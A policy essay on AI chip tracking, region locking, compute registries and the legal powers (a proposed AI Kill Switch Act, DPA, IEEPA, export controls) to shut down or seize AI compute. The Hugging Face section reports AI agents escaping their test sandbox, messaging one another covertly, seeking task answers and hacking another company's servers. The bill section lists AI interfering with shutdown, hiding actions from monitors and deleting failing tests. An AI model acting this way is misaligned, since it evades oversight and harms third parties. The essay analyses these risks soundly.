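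In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, opt-in software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the software could indicate which country a chip is in, but that Nvidia wouldn't elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia's location technology uses communication delays between chips and servers that Nvidia runs.

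Huang went further in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony for the December hearing. He told the senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that no company could stop smuggling alone. The software's usefulness against smugglers is doubtful while it remains optional, since they can decline to install it.

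Even perfect tracking would leave a gap, because a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Scott raised this at the same hearing, citing reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would pass a location check. (His remarks are in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).)

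### Is location verification a kill switch?

The Center for AI Safety argues that ping-based software only times a signal and can't slow a chip or turn it off, so a chip moved to another country would keep working exactly as before. That is true of the software it describes, but a controller might use the location to choose which chips to stop, or make the chips work only in certain places.

The Center says companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The committee's version of the bill seems to require reports in more cases. It would require one whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Given CSIS's point about silent chips, some reports would probably concern chips that were switched off or disconnected for ordinary reasons.

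Location data is more useful to a controller that can already stop chips. Under a licensing scheme, a controller could refuse a licence to any chip by its serial number, but might not know which serial numbers to refuse. If the buyer on record is a shell company in Singapore, only a location check would show that the chip is now in Shanghai.

A controller with worse motives could use the same data to cripple AI development in a particular country. Sales records would identify chips sold to local firms, but they might miss chips bought elsewhere and moved there. Location checks would find those chips too, if the chips stayed online.

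Location data would be less useful for physically seizing chips. With an estimate accurate to 50 miles, soldiers wouldn't know which building to enter, and satellite images already show where most large data centers are. Location data would help more with small clusters that their owners had moved or hidden, though someone would still have to find the building.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a FlexHEG, the tamper-protected processor that enforces rules on an AI chip, could make location verification unnecessary because the rules would apply wherever the chip was.

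The bill is less clear about disabling chips than its supporters suggest. The Center for AI Safety says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That wording doesn't stop a chipmaker from adding one voluntarily. CSIS reads the 2025 draft more strictly, as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. However, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the bill would also have the Commerce Department assess whether additional mechanisms were needed, including ones that could degrade a chip's performance or shut it down.

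Foster has linked location checks to operating licences more directly. In May 2025, Reuters reported that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting. He now intends to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America.

### Region locking

Region locking makes a chip's operation depend on its location. In the strict version that Brass and Aarne describe, the chip stops completely if nobody can verify its location. A milder version might only slow its connections to other chips until the owner explained the problem. Printer makers already do something similar with ink cartridges, which often work only in printers from the same region.

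Once a chip is region-locked, a failed location check can shut it down. A wrong reading could then stop an honest owner's work instead of just leading to a few questions, and an attacker who overwhelmed the landmarks with traffic could stop many owners' work at once. The implementation brief recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious, and using automatic throttling or deactivation only after thorough testing. Waiting for more measurements would protect honest owners from short network failures, but it would also let smuggled chips run for longer.

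A region lock gives the controller less choice over whose chips to stop than individual licences do. Suppose that, in the earlier example of four firms with 25,000 chips each, A and B have their sites in the same country and C and D are abroad. If the controller removes that country from the permitted list, all of A's and B's chips stop, and C gains as much as it would if the controller had refused licences to A and B.

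But the controller can't use this rule to stop A and spare B, because the rule depends only on location and both firms are in the same country. To hurt A, the controller would have to hurt every other owner in the country, including its own allies, and all of them would notice. A could also get its chips running again by shipping them to a permitted country, whereas moving them wouldn't help if the controller had refused licences for those particular chips.

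This protection depends partly on the location checks being imprecise. If they were accurate to 10 km, the controller could draw a forbidden region around A's data center and leave B's outside it. The precision that would help catch smugglers near borders would therefore also let a controller single out one company.

A dishonest landmark operator could single out A even without better precision. In the usual design, a chip's signature identifies it to the landmark, so the operator could ignore replies from A's chips, or record false delays for them, until they failed the check and stopped. A might find it hard to tell this from a network fault. O'Gara and colleagues describe a protocol that tolerates some compromised landmarks, and Brass and Aarne cite research in which manipulating a third of the landmarks shifted a computer's apparent location by about 700 km. Neither result is very reassuring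 if one company or government runs all the landmarks.

O'Gara and colleagues mention that a chip could instead work out its own location and restrict itself. It could send random numbers to several landmarks, time their signed replies with its own clock, and compare the results with a stored map. The clock would have to be reliable, and the chip's owner must not be able to alter it. The chip wouldn't need to identify itself to the landmarks, so their operator would find it harder to refuse service to particular chips, although the network address might still reveal the data center. Whoever could update the map could still cut off a whole country.

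An anonymous check would be less useful to export officials, because they want to know which chips have gone missing and who bought them. To find out, they need to identify each chip and compare its location with a record of where it should be.

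## Registries of chips and large clusters

Governments and researchers have proposed four kinds of record that could show, at least in part, where chips should be and who should have them:

| What the record covers | What it lists | Who reports | Who can read it | How an authority could check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual chips | Serial number, owner, site, past transfers | Chipmakers, resellers and owners | A national regulator or an international body | Random inspections, factory and customs records |
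| Clusters above a certain size | Location and total computing power | Whoever owns or is building the cluster | A government department | Site visits, electricity use, satellite images |
| Cloud customers | Identity, payment details, compute rented | Cloud providers | The provider, and in some cases the government | Audits of the provider's records |
| AI developers | Large training runs, security measures, test results | The developers | A regulator, and sometimes the public | Follow-up questions, audits |

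A chip registry lists owners, who often aren't the users. Most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, for example, would appear under the names of their cloud providers. To work out how much compute Anthropic had, an official would also need the providers' customer records. A registry of developers would include Anthropic but might not record chips.

### Executive Order 14110

The United States came closest to a cluster registry with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster report its existence, its location and its total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines

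- were in a single data center,
- had network links of over 100 Gbit/s, either directly or through other machines in the cluster, and
- could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

At an H100's peak speed, the last condition meant about 101,000 chips, which would draw over 125 megawatts before cooling. (An H100 is about twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, and the order didn't specify a precision, so 50,000 chips might have been enough.)

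This threshold was high enough that the 20,000-chip cluster described earlier wouldn't have counted, although the order's separate rule for large training runs could still have applied to a model trained on it. The single-site condition also left a loophole, since someone with 150,000 H100s could have split them evenly between two data centers without having to report either.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that dropped the single-site condition and raised the networking threshold to 300 Gbit/s. Companies over the thresholds would have reported every quarter, including their plans for the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department thought between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds. In January 2024, it had already sent a mandatory survey to companies it had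 identified as developing large models.

The proposed checks were mostly follow-up questions. The Defense Production Act, the rule's legal basis, also allows the government to inspect companies' books and premises, but the rule didn't set up routine inspections. Ansari finds the same weakness in the European Union and the United Kingdom, which also rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them.

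The department said it needed the information partly so that the government could act to make advanced models "available to the defense industrial base". It discussed stimulating the development of such models, not taking over anyone's chips. Still, the government would have learned from the reports which companies had the compute it might want. The reports would have been confidential unless the president decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defense, which is weak protection if the president is planning a seizure.

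President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). But the Defense Production Act authorized the reporting requirement, so a later president could require the reports again without a new law, as long as Congress keeps that act in force.

### Cloud customers

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and several proposals would extend this "know your customer" duty to cloud providers. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to verify each foreign customer's identity and record their address, means of payment, email, telephone number and IP addresses.

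*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring providers to verify anyone renting compute above a set amount and to refuse unverified customers. To show how seriously governments take the equivalent duty in banking, it cites the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024.

Providers already have much of the necessary data, because they bill customers by the chip-hour. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power and network use, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. A customer could also split a training run between several providers, so that each would see only part of it.

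Customer records might be more useful than a chip registry for stopping a rival developer, because they connect the developer's name to an account that the provider can close without special hardware.

### What governments require in 2026

The US federal proposals closest to a cluster registry are now about energy. In November 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The EIA expects 1,400 responses a year and would publish only aggregate figures, but hasn't said whether answering would be mandatory. A House bill would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán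 Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

Neither proposal is a chip registry, but a site's power capacity limits how many chips it can run. One megawatt can power roughly 1,000 H100s, so the EIA survey would cover sites about a hundred times smaller than those in Biden's order.

Recent state laws register developers rather than hardware. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for large frontier developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act focuses on models and places extra obligations on those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

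Export licensing might have produced a fuller record of chips. The Commerce Department drafted a rule requiring US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Applications under that rule would probably have given the department a list of most foreign buyers.

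Compute Forecast's *Putin Orders State Takeover of Data Centers Missing Reserves* reports that data center operators in Russia must reserve 10% of their space and computing capacity for possible state use, and that the government can put its own temporary managers in charge of those that don't. To enforce this rule, officials need to know each operator's total capacity, which a cluster registry would record.

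### Proposed global registries

Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global registry as part of a "pause button" for AI development. Chipmakers would report how many advanced chips they produced and who bought them. Each chip would have a cryptographic identifier, and an international body would record its owner, location, declared purpose and every transfer. Inspectors would compare these entries with factory output, customs papers and the purchases of large cloud companies.

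Governments could punish owners who didn't comply with the registry, though the registry wouldn't switch anything off by itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest denying these owners firmware updates, cloud services, and even electricity or internet connections. Someone could therefore attack an honest owner with a false entry, particularly if the owner couldn't correct it quickly.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a registry that goes further up the supply chain. It would cover chips with a FlexHEG, other AI chips, data centers, chip factories and the machines in them. The registry would start with a census of existing chips, based on chipmakers' sales records. Inspectors would then make random visits to check that chips were still with their registered owners and showed no signs of tampering. If the chips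 needed operating licences, the authorities could refuse to renew the licence of any chip that wasn't at its registered site.

Random visits can work well with small samples. If inspectors check a share *p* of an owner's chips and the owner has secretly sold *m* of them, the chance of finding at least one missing is about

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵐ*

If an owner has 25,000 chips and inspectors check 250 of them (1%), they have a 63% chance of noticing that 100 are missing and a 99% chance of noticing that 500 are. But this method can't find chips that were never in the registry. Aarne and Petrie concede that a census would probably miss some, because governments could make companies falsify their records. A government that did so could hide its own chips while seeing everyone else's.

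Other proposals differ in who would see the data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have the United States and its allies track advanced chips from fabrication to destruction, partly to keep them from countries outside the group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give each member 120 days to register its chip clusters with an international body and move them into declared facilities. Members would also have to announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days before it happens.

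Gathering the chips in a few buildings would make them easier to monitor but also easier to seize. An army could surround those buildings, whereas it might otherwise have to search for hundreds of small clusters.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a government could set up a registry of chips or data centers in under a year. It suggests including data centers that have no AI chips yet, since their owners could install some later. With a threshold of 1 megawatt, the registry would cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites.

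### What a registry would tell someone planning a seizure

A registry would add little to what satellite images and Epoch AI's public estimates already show about the largest sites. Infrared images can also reveal undeclared data centers by their heat.

Outside observers have more trouble telling what is in a building and who owns it. As Ansari points out, power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and no published study has measured how often it would give a false alarm. Small clusters are even harder to identify. Training BLOOM, an earlier language model, used an average of only about 150 kilowatts. A detailed registry could list even a cluster that small and show which company owned which chips in a shared building.

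A registry would also contain the serial numbers that a controller needs to refuse particular licences. An agency that licensed each chip to a named firm would already have such a registry.

The exact totals in an accurate registry would help a controller predict the result of a selective shutdown. In the earlier example, firms A, B, C and D have 25,000 chips each. Suppose a controller working for A stops all of C's and D's chips, expecting to leave A and B with equal compute. If B really has 30,000 chips, the shutdown instead gives B, a rival, 55% of the working compute. Public estimates could easily be wrong by 5,000 chips.

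But if all four firms could see the totals, B, C and D could notice A buying up chips or taking over someone else's, so the registry gives the controller an advantage mainly when nobody else can read it.

After a seizure, the registry would also show what was missing. If soldiers found 23,500 chips at A's sites and the registry listed 25,000, they would know to look for another 1,500. Without the registry, A might be able to hide those chips and claim they never existed. Outside estimates aren't precise enough to disprove that claim.

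### Does registration lead to confiscation?

Gun owners often argue that registration leads to confiscation, and gun laws provide an example on each side.

In Britain, registration helped the government confiscate handguns. After the Dunblane school shooting, Parliament banned almost all handguns through two Firearms (Amendment) Acts in 1997. The police already knew who had them because owners needed a police certificate that listed each gun. Owners handed in about 162,000 handguns in return for compensation, according to the National Audit Office.

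In the United States, the National Firearms Act of 1934 required owners to register machine guns with the federal government. The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 banned civilians from acquiring newly made ones but let owners keep those they already lawfully had. In more than 50 years, registration had not led to confiscation, and it had become an owner's proof that the gun was legal.

In both countries, the legislature decided what would happen to registered guns. The British records made the ban much easier to enforce, but they didn't cause it. A chip registry would probably also make a seizure easier to carry out once someone had decided on it.

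The effect might be smaller for chips than for guns. Handguns were scattered across many thousands of homes, whereas most AI compute is in large data centers that a government could find without a registry. A registry would most expose the owners of small or hidden clusters, who are also best placed to keep some compute out of a controller's reach.

### Protecting the record

One safeguard is to split the record between two offices, so that one keeps the owners' names and totals, the other keeps the sites and serial numbers, and a code links the two. A corrupt official in either office couldn't produce a target list alone. This wouldn't stop a government that controlled both offices, so keeping the two parts in different countries would be safer.

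Publishing only aggregates, as the EIA plans to do, protects confidentiality less well when there are few owners. If the published total for a region is 60,000 chips and two companies own them all, the one with 25,000 can work out that the other has 35,000.

Limits on access to registry data depend on the law under which it is collected. The EIA would collect its data under a 2018 act that restricts it to statistical uses, which should rule out using it to choose targets. The Defense Production Act protects data less, since it lets the president lift confidentiality. Rivals have also shared sensitive locations without making them public. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union made a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons. The draft AI treaty cites this agreement as a precedent.

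A registry could also avoid collecting chip locations. Each owner would keep its own list and give the regulator a digital fingerprint of every entry, mixed with a secret random number so that nobody could guess the entry's contents. The owner couldn't later change an entry without changing its fingerprint. An inspector would pick some fingerprints at random, and the owner would have to reveal the matching entries and show the chips. The regulator would know how many chips the owner had declared, but would learn their locations only as it inspected them. Smuggling would be harder to investigate, because the regulator couldn't look up a suspicious chip without the owner's help.

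Deleting old entries would limit what a future government could learn about past owners and sites, but smuggling investigators need that history. Deletion is also hard to verify, because an official could keep a copy.

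## Who could lawfully order a shutdown or a takeover

A list of chips and their owners is of little use to an official who has no legal power to act on it. In the United States, most of the relevant powers come from statutes that long predate large AI models. A bill now in the House would add a power specifically for AI.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. A shutdown would need no special chip, because the order would go to the company, whose staff would stop the system with ordinary software.

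The bill covers an AI system if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $2 an hour per H100, $100 million would rent the 20,000-chip cluster for about 104 days. The bill covers a company if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A literal reading could leave out a company whose only large system is new, because a system released this year earned nothing last year. The department's cybersecurity agency would update both definitions every year, so coverage could grow without another vote in Congress.

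A covered company would have to be able to stop its system from running, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts. These could include accounts that the Secretary had identified as posing a risk, even if the risk was only a breach of the company's terms of service. After an incident, the Secretary could therefore order a company to cut off one customer and keep serving the rest, without needing any control over chips. The agency would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling.

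The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. This means any of the following, outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
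- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorized access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The definition has no minimum level of harm, so a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug would arguably meet it. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which is the main legal obstacle to an official using a trivial incident as a pretext for a large shutdown.

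A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. Stan (2026) points out in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the Trump administration would decide when to give such an order. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify this and report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

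Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher figure is nearly 15 times what a company at the $500 million threshold earns from its system in a day. The department would have to hold a hearing before fining anyone, so a company willing to defy an order could keep its system running in the meantime, unless its chips stopped working because their operating licences had expired.

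In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, but by then he will be in the leadership of a Democratic House.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face incident?

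A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, drew attention to the bill but probably didn't shape its text. The sponsors presented the bill as a response to it, but the posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its own part in it (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, 2026).

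OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks, with their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running on these models exploited the software that supplied them with code packages, using it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Some then looked for the answers to their tasks on Hugging Face. On July 11 and 12, they used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to take control of servers there. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

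OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered company under the bill because of its commercial products. It is less clear whether the bill would cover the model that did most of the damage, which was an internal research prototype. The bill defines a covered company as one that offers systems to third parties, but a system only has to have cost enough to develop. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems offered to third parties. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part in the break-in, so the prototype may well have cost enough to be covered.

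The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode took place during a structured test. The department could answer that attacking another company's servers is not part of a test, and that the bill defines red-teaming as done "in a controlled environment". OpenAI's reading is probably more natural, since the exclusion makes no exception for a test that gets out of control.

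The bill might apply more clearly to the less harmful behavior that came first. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving one another messages and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Because this happened during training rather than testing, the exclusion wouldn't obviously apply. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May, so a report would have been due by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in. OpenAI probably wouldn't have filed one, because the managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents were doing.

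An emergency order would have come too late to help. OpenAI's security alert went off on July 19, a week after the worst of the break-in, and the company began stopping the tests that day. Its report to the department would have been due on August 3. By July 28, the company had already deactivated and encrypted the prototype, according to a statement by OpenAI (2026).

### What existing statutes reach

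The Kill Switch Act would let the government stop AI systems but not run them. Among existing statutes, the Defense Production Act (DPA) comes closest to allowing a takeover of compute. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of order. Priority orders, which the government uses regularly, make a company do the government's work before anyone else's. The president can also make companies accept contracts and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defense requires. The government has barely used this allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are largely untested.

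A priority order for 10,000 of firm A's 25,000 chips would require A to run the government's programs first and make some customers wait. An allocation order might go further and reserve A's whole data center for firm C, a defense contractor. A would still own and operate the chips, but C would use them. That would be a seizure and would also deny A its own compute, although the DPA contains no express power to switch anything off.

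The DPA originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A president can't easily seize property without such a law. In April 1952, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He didn't rely on any statute, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. The allocation power is also temporary. Rozenshtein wrote in February that Congress had last extended the DPA through September 2026, so using the allocation power now would depend on a further extension.

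The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president more power to shut down computing than to take it over. A president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest and prohibit transactions involving it. If D were a Chinese company with 25,000 chips in Texas, the president could forbid anyone to operate or service them, leaving them idle but still owned by D. The president could confiscate them only if the United States was fighting or had been attacked, and D had taken part or helped in the hostilities or attack. An American company with no foreign owners is mostly out of reach, although the president could stop it from renting chips to foreigners. Courts may also read the act narrowly. The Supreme Court recently struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs, which relied on IEEPA,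 and Rozenshtein expects similar skepticism toward other vast powers that officials find in ambiguous laws.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 expressly allows the president, once he proclaims a war or a threat of war, to close any facility for communication by wire or put a government department in charge of it. It would be much easier to argue that this power covers a data center's internet links than that it covers the AI chips inside. Closing the links would cut off cloud customers, but a training run with its data on site could continue. If the chips needed short-term operating licences, however, closing the links would also block new licences unless someone delivered them by hand.

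Export controls are the only one of these powers that the government has used to shut down a leading AI service. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

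The legal basis was new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions that using software remotely didn't count as an export, and a bill before Congress would give it power over remote access to controlled items. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued, but the controls lasted less than three weeks. The models were unavailable for most of that time, whether or not the order was lawful.

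On June 26, the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5, which turned a general shutdown into selective denial. DW reports that it lifted the controls a few days later, after Anthropic agreed to security conditions. The department thus gained a say in how Anthropic ran the models, but not the right to run them itself. Mayer Brown notes that another developer limited a new release to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an order.

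### Two attempts at control

In 2025, the Dutch government took partial control of the chipmaker Nexperia without owning or occupying it. Nexperia, which belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and other products. On September 30, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before, because he feared that Nexperia's production capacity and expertise would leave Europe. The order let him block or reverse important company decisions for up to a year, but Nexperia's own managers kept running the factories. In a separate case, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in the company under an administrator.

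Dutch law couldn't give the minister control of Nexperia's operations in China. The company packaged most of its chips there, and in early October the Chinese government blocked their export. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Chinese subsidiary stopped following instructions from headquarters. The minister suspended his order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it. A government that took over a cloud company could have the same trouble with data centers abroad if the staff refused to cooperate or the local government forbade it.

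The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned the terms on which the military could use Claude, a model it already had. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from defense work, or might use the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these threats and notes that they are hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

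Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions and couldn't see how the military was using Claude. The military therefore had working access but lacked permission, which the government would have sought through a DPA order. Rozenshtein thinks the DPA's broad wording slightly favored the government if it only wanted different terms, but that a demand to retrain the model would have been much harder to defend. He also argues that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior.

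Anthropic refused, and the government dropped its threat to use the DPA and applied the supply-chain label instead. The California court ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. But in September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the military's exclusion of Claude under a different statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Nobody has yet tested in court whether the DPA can force an AI company to drop its restrictions.

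### The checks that matter for misuse

How easily an official could abuse these powers depends on what has to happen first, who decides, when the order ends, and what the owner can do about it:

| Power | Trigger | Decider | Expiry | Remedy | Compensation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | None | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court | None |
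| DPA | The president thinks it necessary or appropriate for national defense | President, usually through a department | None for an order, but the power lapses unless Congress renews it | Federal courts | Payment for the work, but nothing specific for displaced customers |
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | President | One year, unless the president renews the emergency | Federal courts | None for a freeze |
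| Section 706, for wires | Proclaimed war or threat of war | President | Six months after the war or threat ends | Federal courts, including a suit for more money | "Just compensation" for government use |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Risk to national security or of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Commerce Department | None | Narrow, because Congress exempted these decisions from ordinary review | None |

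The legal triggers for these powers offer weak protection, because the officials who want to use a power usually decide whether its conditions are met. An armed attack is hard to invent, but officials could more easily allege that an AI system is pursuing an unintended goal. The Kill Switch Act would also exempt the nonpublic information that companies submit about such behavior from freedom-of-information requests.

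None of these laws requires a judge's approval first. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout, so a company could be offline for a week before the department had to respond. The company could also go to the appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The California judgment came exactly six months after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic. A week later, a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

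An expiry date would help a company under an ordinary shutdown order, because the company could restart its system as soon as the order lapsed. It would help much less if the government had stopped the chips by withholding operating licences, because the chips would still need new licences after the order lapsed or a court struck it down. A judge could order the controller to sign new licences but couldn't sign them in its place. Any law that used licences to enforce shutdowns would therefore need to specify who must renew them afterwards, and how quickly.

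American law also makes a shutdown cheaper for the government than a takeover. During the Second World War, the government seized the Pewee coal mine to avert a strike, and the Supreme Court later made it pay for losses from running the mine. The government also ordered gold mines to close so that their workers would go to mines that the war effort needed. When the owners sued, the Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed them nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines. If courts treated data centers the same way, the government would have to pay if an official took over a rival's chips, but might owe nothing if the official only kept them switched off.

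## How control of chips could become control of AI

An official who only keeps a rival's chips switched off may not owe the owner compensation, but doesn't gain any chips either. Whether that is worth doing depends on whether the official wants to deny the rival AI capability or acquire it.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have 40%, 35% and 25% of a country's AI chips, and one controller licenses all the chips. The controller wants A to end up ahead of B and C, perhaps because A has promised something in return.

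### From a command to an advantage

The simplest method is to stop renewing B's and C's licences. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that an authority could use licences for individual devices to "arbitrarily restrict particular users' chips". But this would be hard to hide, because customers would notice the outage, and B and C would suspect the controller even if they couldn't prove it had refused to sign.

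Refusing licences also works less well against developers that rent their compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. A cloud provider can move a customer's work between machines, so if a controller stopped the chips Anthropic was using, the provider might move its work to others. The controller would have to stop all of the provider's chips or persuade the provider to drop Anthropic, and persuasion requires no special hardware. As Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches*, broader shutdowns may cause more collateral damage. Stopping a whole provider would cut off its other customers, possibly including the controller's allies.

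A controller who wants an excuse can write a rule that affects only B and C without naming them. Suppose A's chips come from one manufacturer and B's and C's from another. The controller could announce a security flaw in the chips that B and C use, and suspend those chips until inspectors approved a fix. The flaw might be real, in which case B and C could only dispute how long the inspection should take.

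A FlexHEG can restrict particular kinds of work, so the rule could apply to models instead. For example, the controller could forbid training runs above 10²⁷ operations except by developers that had already completed one safely. If only A had done so, the rule would sound cautious but leave A as the only developer at the frontier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study by the research nonprofit Forethought of how a small group could use AI to seize power, suggests that national security might offer a "plausible justification for restricting other projects", particularly in wartime.

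A rule could also favor a party that had secretly escaped it. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that finds a way to free its own chips from internationally agreed rules and then vetoes any change to those rules. No chips would stop working, but every other state would still have to obey limits that this one ignored. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

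A threat may be more useful than a shutdown, because the controller can use it to demand almost anything. Suppose C earns $20 million a day, and the controller threatens to stop all of C's chips for 30 days unless C gives A its best model. The shutdown would cost C $600 million in revenue. If C thinks there is an even chance that the controller will follow through, it might accept any demand that costs less than $300 million. C might still refuse, since giving in could invite another demand next month. But if C gives in, all the chips keep running, and an outsider checking the licences would find nothing unusual.

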